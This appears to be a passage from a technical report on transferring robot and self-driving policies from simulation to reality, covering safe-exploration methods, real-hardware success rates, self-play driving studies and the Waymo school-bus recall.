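After each batch of real runs, the algorithm measures *p* and adds an allowance for how much worse the next batch might be. The allowance is the probability that the policy chooses an action that exceeds the current torque limit, since a higher limit would permit it, plus the share of the policy's action probabilities that the latest training update may have changed. The algorithm treats all of these actions as unsafe and sets the torque limit T to D divided by the total. With D = 0.5, a measured *p* of 15% and an allowance of 10 percentage points, T is 0.5/0.25 = 2 newton-metres. If the total rises to 50%, T falls to 1 newton-metre.

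In simulated tests, the algorithm kept the expected damage within the limit, and leaving out either part of the allowance led to violations. A real two-armed robot had to swirl a full cup of almonds without spilling. In five repetitions, it spilled an average of 7.8 almonds over about eight minutes of operation, compared with 18.2 without torque limits.

The real joints had much more friction than the simulated ones, so the researchers had to start at a torque of 1.8 newton-metres, with D set to 1.3. The algorithm is certain to be safe in its first batch only if the starting torque is below D, because *p* could be as high as 1. The reality gap therefore removed the initial guarantee, although the measured damage stayed within the limit in the three runs they monitored.

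The hospital could apply the same idea to speed. Doubling the robot's speed quadruples its collision energy, so its share of unsafe steps would first have to fall to a quarter of the current share. But the robot would have to spend some time too close to people for the hospital to measure that share.

### Choosing among policies from the simulator

Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki (2022), in *SafeAPT*, restrict real trials to a collection of policies prepared in advance. Each policy aims at a different outcome. For each outcome, the simulator keeps the policy whose safety score is highest in the worst of several simulated conditions. On the real robot, one statistical model predicts each policy's safety and another predicts its reward. Both start from the simulated scores and correct them after every trial. SafeAPT considers a policy only if

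μ − κσ ≥ required safety score

where μ is the predicted safety score, σ is the uncertainty of the prediction, and κ sets how cautious to be. Of the policies that pass, it tries the one with the greatest expected improvement in reward.

If the model's uncertainty is accurate, κ = 2 keeps the chance of a violation below 2.3% per trial. Over 15 independent trials, the chance of at least one violation could reach 29%. Using κ = 3 lowers that 15-trial chance to about 2%, but the robot then rejects more policies that might have earned a higher reward.

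The researchers had a real robot arm hit a hockey puck across a whiteboard towards a target 10 cm from a forbidden zone. When they used a few careful real trials to correct the safety scores from simulation, the puck never entered the zone in eight repetitions of 15 shots. Without the correction, it entered the zone an average of 4.4 times per repetition. The uncorrected scores were already worst cases over a range of friction values, so in this experiment the real trials made the robot considerably safer than relying on cautious scores from simulation alone.

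By the 3/n rule, 120 shots without a violation put the risk below about 2.5% per shot, if the shots were independent. That risk is acceptable when shooting a puck. In simulation, however, the method broke its limit about once in every three repetitions of a task in which an arm had to reach around obstacles.

### Adapting without forgetting

A robot that keeps learning can also lose abilities it had. A delivery robot that trains on dry floors all summer might forget how to drive on wet ones. Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, address this by adding a penalty to training on the real robot:

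(w/2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ̃ᵢ)²

Here θᵢ is one of the policy network's parameters, θ̃ᵢ is its value at the end of simulated training, and *w* sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ measures how strongly the policy's choice of action depended on that parameter in the randomized simulations. Training can then change unimportant parameters freely but tends to keep important ones close to their simulation-trained values. For safety, real-world training reduces cost as well as raising reward, and its cost limit is one tenth of the one used in simulation.

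A real robot arm practised reaching for four targets in turn. Training for reward alone made it speed up, overshoot and hit its joint limits, while training for both reward and cost made it slow down near the target. Without the penalty, the policy adapted faster to the current target but did worse on the other three. In a second task, 100 practice runs raised the success rate for grasping a box from 20% to 60%, and the adapted policy caused no collisions in the final tests. These figures come from only five repetitions.

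No theorem guarantees that the practice runs are safe. The penalty can slow the correction of a fault, because it also preserves unsafe behavior learned in the simulator. Josifovski and colleagues found that the policy took longer to become safe where the simulation-trained policy had performed badly. Their method also assumes that real conditions stay within the range randomized in simulation, and it can't detect when they leave that range.

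Daneshmand and colleagues restrict the changes more tightly. They freeze the policy trained in simulation and train a small add-on with about 1% as many adjustable parameters. In an hour of practice at jumping, this raised a real robot's reward from −19 to −7, while training all the parameters raised it only to about −15. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) reports more than 100 training runs on three kinds of real robot and finds that common default training settings can make learning unstable. Learning became stable when the robots kept earlier experience in memory and updated their policies more slowly.

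### When to freeze, correct or explore

The real-world trials of these methods put tyres, pucks, almonds and the robots at risk, but not people. A hospital therefore has good reason to freeze its policy by default and make exceptions for particular problems.

When engineers suspect an error in the simulator, they should first check whether the robot's logs already cover the situation. If they do, the robot doesn't need to explore. A delivery robot brakes thousands of times a day, so its logs will show when the brakes are worn, and the engineers can correct the simulator and retrain the policy. The lifetime error budget of Tangri and Calliess allows any number of such updates, and engineers can add logs from a retired baseline to the simulator without invalidating the next test.

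Sometimes engineers can identify an error in a simulator but not easily remove it. In *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Neighbor Action Estimation* (2026), researchers discovered during deployment on real robot arms that their simulated gripper lacked a coupling part, so a policy that was gentle in simulation could press too hard in reality. They reduced the gripper's permitted movement from 2 cm to 1.5 cm and then 1 cm, and trained the policy further in the same faulty simulator. This prevented damage to the real equipment without any real-world learning.

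If the logs don't cover the situation, collecting more of them under the same cautious policy won't help. The hospital then has to choose between accepting a timid robot and allowing some exploration. Exploration is reasonable only if all of the following hold:

- The worst result of a single trial is acceptable, given caps on speed and force that the policy can't override.
- Engineers have tested the fallback on the real robot, in the kinds of situation that the exploration will reach.
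- The robot's sensors reliably detect the harm in question, because none of these methods can respond to a cost that the robot doesn't record.
- Somebody can stop the trials when conditions change.

The back corridor meets these conditions if staff close it at night and the robot enters very slowly. The part of the robot's behaviour that determines how closely it passes frail patients should stay frozen, because learning this by trial and error fails the first condition. After the corridor trials, the engineers should also freeze the new policy and test it like any other candidate before the robot uses it among patients.

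## How often robots trained in simulation fail on real hardware

How cautious the hospital has to be depends partly on how often policies trained in simulation fail on real machines. Robotics papers rarely measure harm, but many report how often a robot completes its task, and some explain why it failed.

### A hand that turns a Rubik's cube

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI trained a policy entirely in simulation to control a five-fingered robot hand. A standard solving program computed the moves, and the policy only had to carry them out.

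Their version of domain randomization starts from a single simulated environment and widens the ranges as the policy improves. By the end, the simulated cube was 4.9 to 6.6 cm across and weighed 36 to 158 g, and gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s². Friction, delays, tendon stiffness, sensor noise and lighting also varied. To imitate effects the simulator left out, the researchers used untrained neural networks with random weights to disturb the hand's actions and push the cube. In other simulated environments, policies trained this way did better than policies trained against an adversary that learned to cause failures. The researchers think variety helps more than a strong adversary.

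The researchers also recorded how the real hand's joints responded to a series of commands and adjusted the simulated hand to match. They made no such adjustment for the cube.

Each policy had ten trials on the real robot hand. The hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it, which is as hard as solving it. The full sequence took 43 operations: 26 quarter turns of a face, the most that any cube needs, and 17 flips of the whole cube. A trial ended early if the hand dropped the cube or spent 128 seconds on one operation. The best policy, after months of training, finished the sequence in two trials and got at least halfway in six when it read the face angles from sensors inside the cube. With cameras alone, it got halfway in two trials and never finished. With ten trials, two successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%.

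The researchers did not trace the drops to particular causes, but drops seemed to them more common early in a trial. In simulation, too, the policy failed most often on its first few flips. The policy has a memory, and its time per flip falls from about 5.6 seconds to 4 as it learns how the current cube behaves. Some drops may therefore happen because the policy has not yet adapted, even when the physical conditions are well within the ranges randomized in training.

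Simulated scores were also misleading on an easier task, turning a block to a series of target orientations. A policy trained with hand-chosen ranges averaged 42.5 successes out of a possible 50 in simulation but only 2.7 on the real hand. The best policy averaged 46.7 in simulation and 32 on the real hand. When the researchers reran an old policy that had once averaged 18.8 on the real hand, it averaged 4, presumably because they had since changed both the hardware and the simulation. A hospital that replaces its robot's wheels or motors should therefore test the policy again, even if the policy itself hasn't changed.

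### A drone that races champions

Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, raced a drone called Swift against three human champions through a course of seven gates. Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time. It lost eight races, nearly a third of the total, through collisions (four with the opponent and four with a gate), and two because it was slower.

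The drone's designers trained a policy in simulation, flew it for about 50 seconds under a motion-capture system, and measured how the real accelerations and the drone's own position estimates differed from the simulated ones. They then added these errors to the simulator and trained the policy further there, instead of randomizing the drone's dynamics. Their model of the air's effect on the drone also came from real flights on the track. In simulated tests with realistic aerodynamics or sensor noise, policies trained without this data, including one that used domain randomization, could not complete a single lap.

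The simulator did not include an opponent, and Swift had no information about the other drone during races, so it flew as if the course were empty. Some of the collisions between the drones may have been the human pilot's fault, though. The simulator did include the gates and penalized hitting them, so the four losses from gate crashes came from a hazard the policy had trained on. Passing close to the edge of a gate saves time but leaves less room for error. Swift also kept flying for the fastest expected time when it was ahead, whereas a human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash.

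### Walking robots in 2025 and 2026

Legged robots now provide the best evidence that policies trained in simulation can work in reality. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025) reports that four policies for a Unitree Go1, including one for recovering from falls, transferred to the real robot without further training. More recent papers quantify such results.

In *SSR*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to cross stairs, gaps and platforms using a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in view. In simulation, they varied the terrain, the floor's friction (from 0.2 to 1.25), the load, the motors' strength, the delay before an action takes effect and the camera's position. They also pushed the simulated robot every 12 seconds. To make its gait natural, they used 71 recordings of movement totalling less than nine minutes.

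On obstacles no larger than those in training, the real robot succeeded in 79 of 80 trials. It also succeeded in 17 of 20 trials on a 90 cm gap and 19 of 20 on a 45 cm platform, though the largest in training were 80 cm and 40 cm. Four of the five failures therefore came on the oversized obstacles. If size made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 24 times. However, the extra failures may not be due to a lack of training at those sizes, because a wider gap is harder to cross even for a robot that has trained on it. Outdoors, the robot walked 1.3 km in 40 minutes without a misstep.

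Robots can fail even within the ranges they were trained on. *STEP* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports 98 successes in 100 trials of another humanoid. Both failures came at a 70 cm gap, although training had covered gaps from 15 to 75 cm. Across the two studies, six of the seven failures happened at gaps, probably because a robot can correct a poor step with the next one but can't correct a jump in mid-air.

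New combinations of familiar obstacles cause some failures too. The humanoid in *HC2Robot* (2026) succeeded in 79 of 80 trials on single types of terrain. On courses that mixed stairs, gaps and slopes in arrangements it had not trained on, it completed all 20 trials at the easiest level, 19 at the middle level and 17 at the hardest.

The four-legged robot in *StairMaster* (2026) also failed more often on steeper stairs. It climbed open-backed stairs in 28 of 30 trials at an incline of 37° and 19 of 30 at 55°. The success rate fell sharply when the researchers left camera noise out of the training simulator. Lyu and colleagues tested a more serious sensor fault, a frozen depth image, in simulation. Every version of their policy failed every time on gaps and stepping stones.

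### Robots that handle objects

Results for handling objects vary much more. *Collective Learning for Unified Robotic Manipulation via Predictive Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) reports 20 trials each of six tasks on a KUKA robot arm, with no real-world training. The arm reached a target position 18 times and pressed a button 16 times, but opened a drawer only 14 times and a window 13 times. The real drawer tilted slightly when the arm pulled it, an effect the simulator probably lacked.

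The best reported success rates are very high. *Video2Sim2Real* (2026) reports an average success rate of 95.7% over seven tasks for a robot hand that learns from a single video of a person. On the same tasks, three other methods succeeded in 16 of 35, 2 of 35 and 1 of 33 trials. They failed mainly by touching the object in the wrong place and gripping it too weakly.

At the other extreme, the best of five policies in *AffordSim* (2026) succeeded in 10 of 40 trials and hung a mug on a rack once in ten attempts. The same tasks were the hardest in simulation, so the low score does not imply a large gap between simulated and real performance.

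Humanoids must also balance while they use their hands. In *SUGAR* (2026), a humanoid succeeded in 46 of 60 trials of tasks such as carrying a box and sitting on a chair, with help from a motion-capture system. *RESET* (2026) tested fixed programs that had been checked in simulation, not trained policies. These succeeded in 210 of 240 trials on three robots with fixed bases. On a humanoid, they succeeded in 13 of 40 trials (32.5%), compared with 84% in simulation.

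Training on many simulated demonstrations can still work better than training on a few real ones. *Zero-HLM* (2026) compares humanoid policies trained on each kind. With 100 demonstrations each, the two kinds of policy succeeded about as often in the original set-up. The researchers then moved the robot's starting point, the table or the objects. A policy trained on 800 simulated demonstrations, which covered more positions, succeeded in 69% of trials, compared with 23% for one trained on the 100 real demonstrations.

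The table compares the cases for which the conditions of training are clearest.

| Robot and task | Varied in simulation | Real data used | Real successes | Where the failures lay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akkaya and colleagues: hand, full cube sequence | Cube size and mass, friction, gravity, delays, sensor noise, lighting | Joint movements of the real hand | 2 of 10 | Unknown; possibly inside the ranges |
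| Kaufmann and colleagues: racing drone | Starting position, but not dynamics | About 50 seconds of flight for the final training, plus flights to model the air's effects | 15 of 25 races | 4 collisions with an opponent (not simulated), 4 with gates (simulated), 2 slower races |
| Yu and colleagues: humanoid, obstacles of trained size | Terrain, friction, load, motors, delay, camera | Recorded movements for the gait | 79 of 80 | Largest gap in the training range |
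| Yu and colleagues: same humanoid, larger obstacles | As above | As above | 36 of 40 | Outside the ranges |
| Lyu and colleagues: humanoid, five tasks | Terrain, sensor noise | Reference movements for the gait | 98 of 100 | Gap inside the training range |
| *HC2Robot*: humanoid, single and mixed terrain | Terrain | None from the robot | 135 of 140 | 4 on new combinations, 1 on a familiar type of platform |
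| *StairMaster*: four-legged robot, open stairs | Camera noise | None from the robot | 47 of 60 | 11 of 13 on the steeper stairs |
| *Collective Learning for Unified Robotic Manipulation via Predictive Dynamics Adaptation*: arm, six tasks | Type of robot | None from this arm | 95 of 120 | 13 of 25 with the drawer or window; the drawer's tilt was probably not simulated |
| *Zero-HLM*: humanoid, shifted positions | Positions of robot, table and objects | None from the robot | 69 of 100 | Unknown |

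The hospital can respond to failures outside the training ranges by narrowing the operating domain, for example by keeping a walking robot away from wide gaps. Narrowing the domain this way doesn't prevent failures inside the ranges, such as those at the 70 cm gap or the race-course gates, so the real success rate on ordinary jobs also matters, even when the simulated rate is close to 100%.

### Why contact is harder

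*Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) reports that simulation-trained policies are already widely used in industry for walking, but that poor models of touch sensors and motors have held the method back for handling objects in a robot's fingers. A hand touches unfamiliar objects at several points and often blocks the camera's view of them, while a walking robot mostly touches the ground with its feet, and its makers can measure its body in advance.

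Margins for error are also smaller for a robot's fingers than for its feet. On the hardest stairs in Yu and colleagues' simulated tests, a 22 cm foot had 3 cm to spare. In the cube experiment, the camera-based estimate of the cube's position was off by about 6.5 mm in reality and 2.6 mm in simulation. An error of 6.5 mm hardly matters for the foot, but it can make a finger miss the edge it has to push.

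Small errors in position can cause large errors in force. Suppose a cup pushes back with 10 newtons for every millimetre that a gripper squeezes it, and the gripper closes to a width that would apply 15 newtons to the simulated cup. If the real cup is 2 mm narrower, the gripper fails to hold it, and if it is 2 mm wider, the gripper squeezes it with 35 newtons.

Friction is also hard to simulate accurately. Aljalbout and colleagues note that real friction depends on how fast two surfaces slide past each other, and that simplified contact models can produce forces that don't exist in reality. According to Muratore and colleagues, simulators often underestimate friction, so a policy's commands may be too weak to get the real robot moving. Simulators also disagree with one another. *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* (2025) reports that controllers for a four-legged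 robot with an arm caused oscillations in one simulator and drifting feet in another.

Some researchers avoid relying on the simulator for contact. In *Where to Touch, How to Contact* (2026), a learned policy chooses where to touch an object, and a conventional controller works out the motion. The robot succeeded in 22 of 25 trials (88%) in which it used its surroundings to reposition an object, and errors in visual tracking probably caused the failures. A single policy trained to handle the whole task succeeded in 35% of real-world trials. In *TDC* (2026), a policy predicts the direction in which the robot should yield to or apply force, and people can set the strength by hand.

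*SARI* (2026) uses simulation to teach a robot to approach an object and real demonstrations to teach it to handle contact. With objects in new positions, its success rate ranged from 81% for a book to 25% for a drawer. Some tasks evidently remain hard even with real contact data, so simulation can't be the only cause of low success rates.

A hospital robot that only drives along corridors avoids most of these difficulties, but its success there is poor evidence that it can safely open drawers or hand a cup to a patient.

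### Success rates as evidence of safety

A robot can complete its task and still hit something on the way. Lyu and colleagues had their humanoid climb and descend stairs backwards, without a view of the steps behind it, and counted all 20 trials as successes. In the run they illustrate, the robot's foot struck a stair before the robot succeeded. This scoring is reasonable for stair climbing, but a hospital would also want to know about the impact.

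*Terrain-Indexed Motion Priors and Geometric Support for Extreme Humanoid Parkour* (2026) states that conclusions about the safety of contact need measurements beyond successful crossings. Yu and colleagues measured the peak force on their humanoid's feet, but they did so in simulation and used it as a sign of smooth walking. The peak force averaged about 460 to 520 newtons, roughly the weight of a 50 kg person, which would matter if the robot stepped on someone's foot. The trials of SPiDR on a Go1 and a model race car measured a safety cost on real hardware, but not harm to people.

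There were too few trials to establish a low failure rate. By the exact form of the 3/n rule, 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a failure rate as high as 14%. Two failures in 100 are compatible with about 6%, even if one treats five different tasks as a single experiment. Even if the delivery robot's true success rate is 98%, at 50 trips a day it fails once a day on average, and the hospital's ten robots together fail ten times.

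Researchers also choose what to test. *HuGo* (2026) used a language model to write humanoid controllers, then ran the three with the best simulated scores for each of two tasks 15 times each on a real robot. The best controller for each task succeeded in 93.3% of trials on one and 66.7% on the other, but some of the others succeeded less often than in simulation. The researchers mainly attribute this to differences between simulation and hardware in contact and in how accurately the robot followed commands. Reporting these losses is useful because a hospital that deploys the controller with the best simulated score may get one that does worse than others on the real robot.

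Other papers report transfer without a success rate. *AGILE* (2026) demonstrates five humanoid tasks on real hardware but evaluates them only qualitatively, because the team had no external motion-capture system. The problems it reports from development were inaccurate models of motors and contact, and policies too aggressive for real motors to follow. Final failure counts usually omit such early failures, although these are the ones a hospital would face when it first switches on a new robot.

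Researchers can reasonably accept a fall rate of one in twenty in a laboratory, where a fall means some repairs and a few minutes' delay, and people can stay clear of the robot. Of the robots in the table, only Swift shared its space with another vehicle that had its own goal, and four of its ten defeats were due to collisions with that vehicle.

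## What the record of simulated and driverless cars shows

Cars are a harder test than laboratory robots because other road users have their own goals and can get hurt when something goes wrong. Researchers have trained several driving policies almost entirely in simulation, but few have driven a real car. Waymo has thousands of driverless cars on public roads, but it developed them with much real driving as well as simulation.

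### Learning to drive among copies

Scripted drivers in a simulator imitate people poorly. Self-play replaces them with copies of the policy being trained, so the traffic becomes more competent as the policy improves. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues used this method at Apple in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). In their simulator, Gigaflow, a single neural network controls up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians on a map, each trying to reach randomly chosen destinations. Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres, took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors, and used no recordings of human drivers.

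Identical copies would give one another little practice with surprises, so the researchers vary the reward. Each road user earns a weighted sum:

reward = w₁ × progress − w₂ × collisions − w₃ × red lights run − …

Further terms cover stop signs, lane position and harsh movements. The simulator draws new weights for every road user. A low w₃ tends to produce a driver who runs red lights, and a few drivers will go against the traffic. The policy receives its own weights as an input but not anyone else's, so it has to learn to cope with other drivers however reckless they are. This extends domain randomization from friction and delay to the behaviour of other road users. After training, engineers can make the same network drive cautiously by choosing suitable weights.

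The researchers then tested the policy on three outside benchmarks without training it further. CARLA has long routes with hand-designed hazards, while nuPlan and Waymax start from recordings of real traffic. The policy scored higher on each benchmark than the best earlier system, even though that system was specialized for it.

### What three million kilometres measures

In a longer test, Gigaflow's cars averaged over 3 million km between incidents, or 17.5 years of non-stop driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for human drivers in the United States, and one crash per 24,800 km for a human benchmark in San Francisco.

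But the simulated traffic was unusually favourable. The researchers reduced the random disturbances, let the cars act more often, and set the weights of every road user to put safety first, so each car shared the road only with careful copies of itself. They wanted to show that the simulator could run realistic traffic for a long time without crashes. The figure is good evidence of that, but it is little evidence of how often the policy would crash among people.

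The Waymax results suggest how much the other traffic matters. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The researchers attributed most of them to simulated drivers who swerved into the car or to scenes that began with a collision already under way, and judged five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. Each scene covers less than 100 metres, so the total distance is less than about 4,400 km. The policy therefore had at least one avoidable collision per 900 km, over three thousand times the incident rate among careful copies. This isn't an estimate for real roads either, because the scenes include many merges and unprotected turns, and the simulated drivers behave oddly.

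Gigaflow also leaves out most of perception, since the policy receives the positions and speeds of nearby road users instead of camera images. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that they worked only in simulation, and that engineers will have to apply transfer methods before anyone can make claims about real driving.

### An attempt to prepare the method for a real city

Researchers at the University of Tartu in Estonia want to deploy a self-play policy on their city's streets. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained two policies on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes, using a simulator they modified to resemble Gigaflow. One policy used Deep Sets, a type of network similar to Gigaflow's, and the other used a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The table gives their driving scores on three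 sets of CARLA routes. The score reflects the share of the route completed, with deductions for infractions.

| CARLA routes | Gigaflow score | Tartu Deep Sets score | Tartu Transformer score | Route completed by the Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 | 93 | 30 | 29 | 84% |
| LAV | 99 | 27 | 17 | 80% |
| Longest6 | 92 | 18 | 23 | 67% |

These scores do not refute the Gigaflow results, because the Tartu networks are about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and trained on 57 and 630 years of simulated driving, compared with 9,500 for Gigaflow. Gigaflow had also trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps, which the Tartu policies had never encountered.

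The Transformer's scores were low, and it lost many of its points by breaking traffic rules and taking wrong turns. Over all the CARLA tests, it hit other vehicles 15 times and a pedestrian once, which the researchers consider broadly similar to Gigaflow's record.

Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 of the policy's red-light violations. In about 16% of them, the car had used the oncoming lane to drive around the stop line. Their simulator penalized a car for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane that enters the junction, so the detour carried no penalty. The policy was responding correctly to a faulty cost function, so more realistic physics would not have prevented this. On a real street, the same maneuver could put the car in the path of oncoming traffic.

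The other 84% came mostly from a difference in definitions. CARLA, unlike the other simulator, also counts a violation when the light turns red after the car has crossed the line but before it has fully entered the junction. A company that compares simulated and real violation rates could be misled in the same way if its simulator and the police apply different rules.

The policy also failed to learn who has priority. In 63 staged meetings between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line, the cars never collided, but in 59% of the meetings the car on the main road wrongly gave way. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one case. Two copies of the policy can avoid colliding because they follow the same habits, but a human driver on the main road expects the other car to wait. Tests among copies would not reveal this danger.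 A delivery robot trained only among other robots might likewise never learn that a porter with a bed expects it to move aside.

The car did not reliably give way to pedestrians either. When somebody was waiting at a crossing, it stopped in 39% of 64 trials. When the pedestrian was already walking across, it passed in front of them in 15% of trials. The researchers had included no reward for giving way to pedestrians, so the policy evidently learned to do so sometimes from being trained to avoid collisions.

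The random rewards worked as intended, and a single weight can have a large effect. In the Tartu simulator, reaching the next waypoint gives a reward of 0.25, and a collision at speed *v* (in metres per second) brings a penalty of C × (1 + 0.1*v*), where C is a random weight between 0 and 1. At 10 m/s, the penalty is 0.2 for a car with C = 0.1, less than the reward for one waypoint, and 2 for a car with C = 1, equal to the reward for eight. Cars with C below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, although only 19% of random pairs would include at least one such car. For the CARLA tests, the researchers set C to its maximum.

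During training, the researchers multiplied every steering command by a hidden factor between 0.9 and 1.1, and every acceleration command by another. Without this variation, the policies made no meaningful progress when moved to another simulator, CARLA, because they steered too much or too little. A modest difference in how a car responds to the wheel can therefore make a policy fail, even when both cars are simulated. Domain randomization can be a simple remedy if the engineers know what to vary. Gigaflow varied similar properties but gave the policy their values. A policy that is not given these values has to correct the car's course from what it observes, as it would have to on a real road with worn tyres.

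Sisask and colleagues conclude that the collision rate is still too high for real traffic. Their policies also rely on perfect knowledge of every nearby object, but a real car can't detect a cyclist behind a wall. The researchers propose larger networks, longer training, explicit rewards for obeying the traffic code, and training with hidden objects and detection errors.

### Which self-play systems have driven real cars

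*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from Xiaomi's carmaking division, provides the clearest example from that year. It describes a policy called DriveRL that controlled a small fleet of cars in real traffic, including on a crowded city street. The engineers started their simulated scenes from recordings of the company's own cars, let the policy control some of the surrounding vehicles, and randomized the conditions widely. They also added recorded mistakes by the cars' detection software, which the Tartu researchers had yet to do. The report gives no mileage, collision count or number of human interventions for the road trial. The trial shows that such a policy can drive a real car in traffic, but the report gives no basis for estimating how safely.

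Self-play can also be just one part of the training. PlusAI, which develops driverless trucks, starts from more than 7 million miles of human driving data and uses self-play to create difficult traffic, for example by commanding 60% of the simulated vehicles to change lanes at once. According to PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a separate safety layer, which is a form of shield, checks the truck's planned paths for collisions before the truck follows one. The company claims that its driving is moving beyond human capability, but the document includes no road results to support this.

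Other groups have worked on making self-play policies drive from camera images. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, trained a policy on exact positions, used it to teach a second policy that works from simple rendered images, and then adapted that second policy to real photographs. In HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs scenes from real camera recordings, the adapted policy completed 50% of its routes on average. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TerraTransfer*, also trained a driving policy by self-play, then taught a camera system to work with it and tested the result in HUGSIM. They note that self-play had been largely confined to traffic simulation because it normally works from exact positions instead of camera images.

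A further obstacle is that policies trained by self-play may not behave like human drivers. *SPACeR* (2025), which presents another self-play method, identifies this as one of the main challenges for real-world use, since a policy that maximizes its reward may behave unpredictably. It rewards the policy for resembling a model trained on human driving. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, add a small amount of human driving to the training instead. Sisask and colleagues also suggest adding human data for rules such as giving way, which they find hard to express as a reward. Adding human data gives up some of the appeal of learning entirely in simulation, but a policy can't work out customs such as who goes first at a junction from physics.

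### Waymo as a different kind of evidence

Waymo's fleet doesn't test simulated exploration alone, because the company also learns from driving on real roads. According to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, Waymo's driving system had passed 100 million miles by July 2025 and was adding about two million a week. With that much driving, Waymo can find faults on the road and change the whole fleet's software in response, although the change does not always end the problem. Waymo also has an interest in realistic simulation. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues measured the realism of their simulated drivers on the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public test of how well simulated road users reproduce real driving.

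A recall of a driverless car, which is usually a software update, shows that a residual failure occurred but not that a difference between the simulator and the road caused it. The engineers might never have simulated the situation, or they might have simulated it accurately and not counted the result as a fault. The sensors might also have failed for reasons unrelated to training.

### The school-bus recall

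American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped bus while students were getting off. The regulator judged it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking public and school buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do, and most of the fleet received it in mid-September. With this software, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on while the lights were still flashing. Waymo states that this behaviour appeared only when the prediction method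 changed.

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed the bus. Engineers identified the cause in October, and the company installed a correction on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December it decided to issue a formal recall. It knew of 12 related police citations, from 25 September to 14 November, and of no collisions.

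At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 14 million miles in those seven weeks, or 1.2 million miles per citation. By the 3/n rule, testers driving ordinary routes would have needed about 3.6 million miles for a 95% chance of at least one citation. Mileage is a poor measure of how bad this fault was, because most miles include no stopped school bus. If a car encountered one every 10,000 miles (an invented figure), the fleet had about 1,400 encounters, and roughly one in 120 led to a citation. About 360 staged or simulated encounters would have had the same 95% chance of revealing the fault, provided the test reproduced whatever triggered it.

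A simpler check would be to run the new software on recordings of the old software waiting behind buses and look for cases where the new software would drive on. The recordings can't show what would happen after that, but the engineers wouldn't need to know, because driving on is itself a violation. The filing mentions "successful validation" of the correction but describes no simulation, so it doesn't show whether Waymo had run such a check on the August release.

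### Incidents after the correction

On 24 November 2025, Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo about a letter from the school district in Austin, Texas. According to Topka's *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), the district's letter listed 19 incidents of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses and asked the company to stop operating while students were travelling to and from school. This narrower operating domain would have prevented most such violations in Austin, whatever their cause. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that five of the incidents occurred in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software. The company believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers do.

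The incidents continued, with one in Austin on 12 January 2026 and another two days later that involved a bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, opened an investigation into these and similar cases. It had not yet determined the probable cause when it described the investigation.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo completed the update. Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

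The regulator's count shows that violations continued after the update, but they may have become less frequent. About eight weeks passed between the first known case and the completed update, and about fifty between the update and the query. If there had been 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second, the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.5 to 0.6, even though most incidents came after the update. Waymo's reply is also inconclusive, because an absence of citations could mean either that the cars now stop or that nobody has issued a ticket. Comparing the number of violations per stopped bus before and after the update would show whether the cars improved.

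The cause of the later incidents is a separate question. Engineers could start with the car's records from the moment before it moved. If the car had not detected the flashing lights or the stop arm, the fault lies in detection. If it had detected them and drove on anyway, the fault lies in how the software chooses between waiting and moving, as in the original recall.

The engineers would then replay the encounter in the simulator with the car's software from the time, as the GoMentum researchers did with some of their track runs. If the simulated car also drives on, the simulator was good enough to reveal the fault, and Waymo either didn't test that situation or didn't count the result as a failure. If the simulated car waits, something in the simulation differs from the street, such as the appearance of the lights or the movement of the children, and only this result would be evidence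 of a reality gap. The fault in the original recall involved predicting other road users, whose behaviour is hard to simulate, which is a reason to suspect such a gap. But a new prediction method can clash with an old rule even in a perfect simulator.

### Closed freeways and flooded roads

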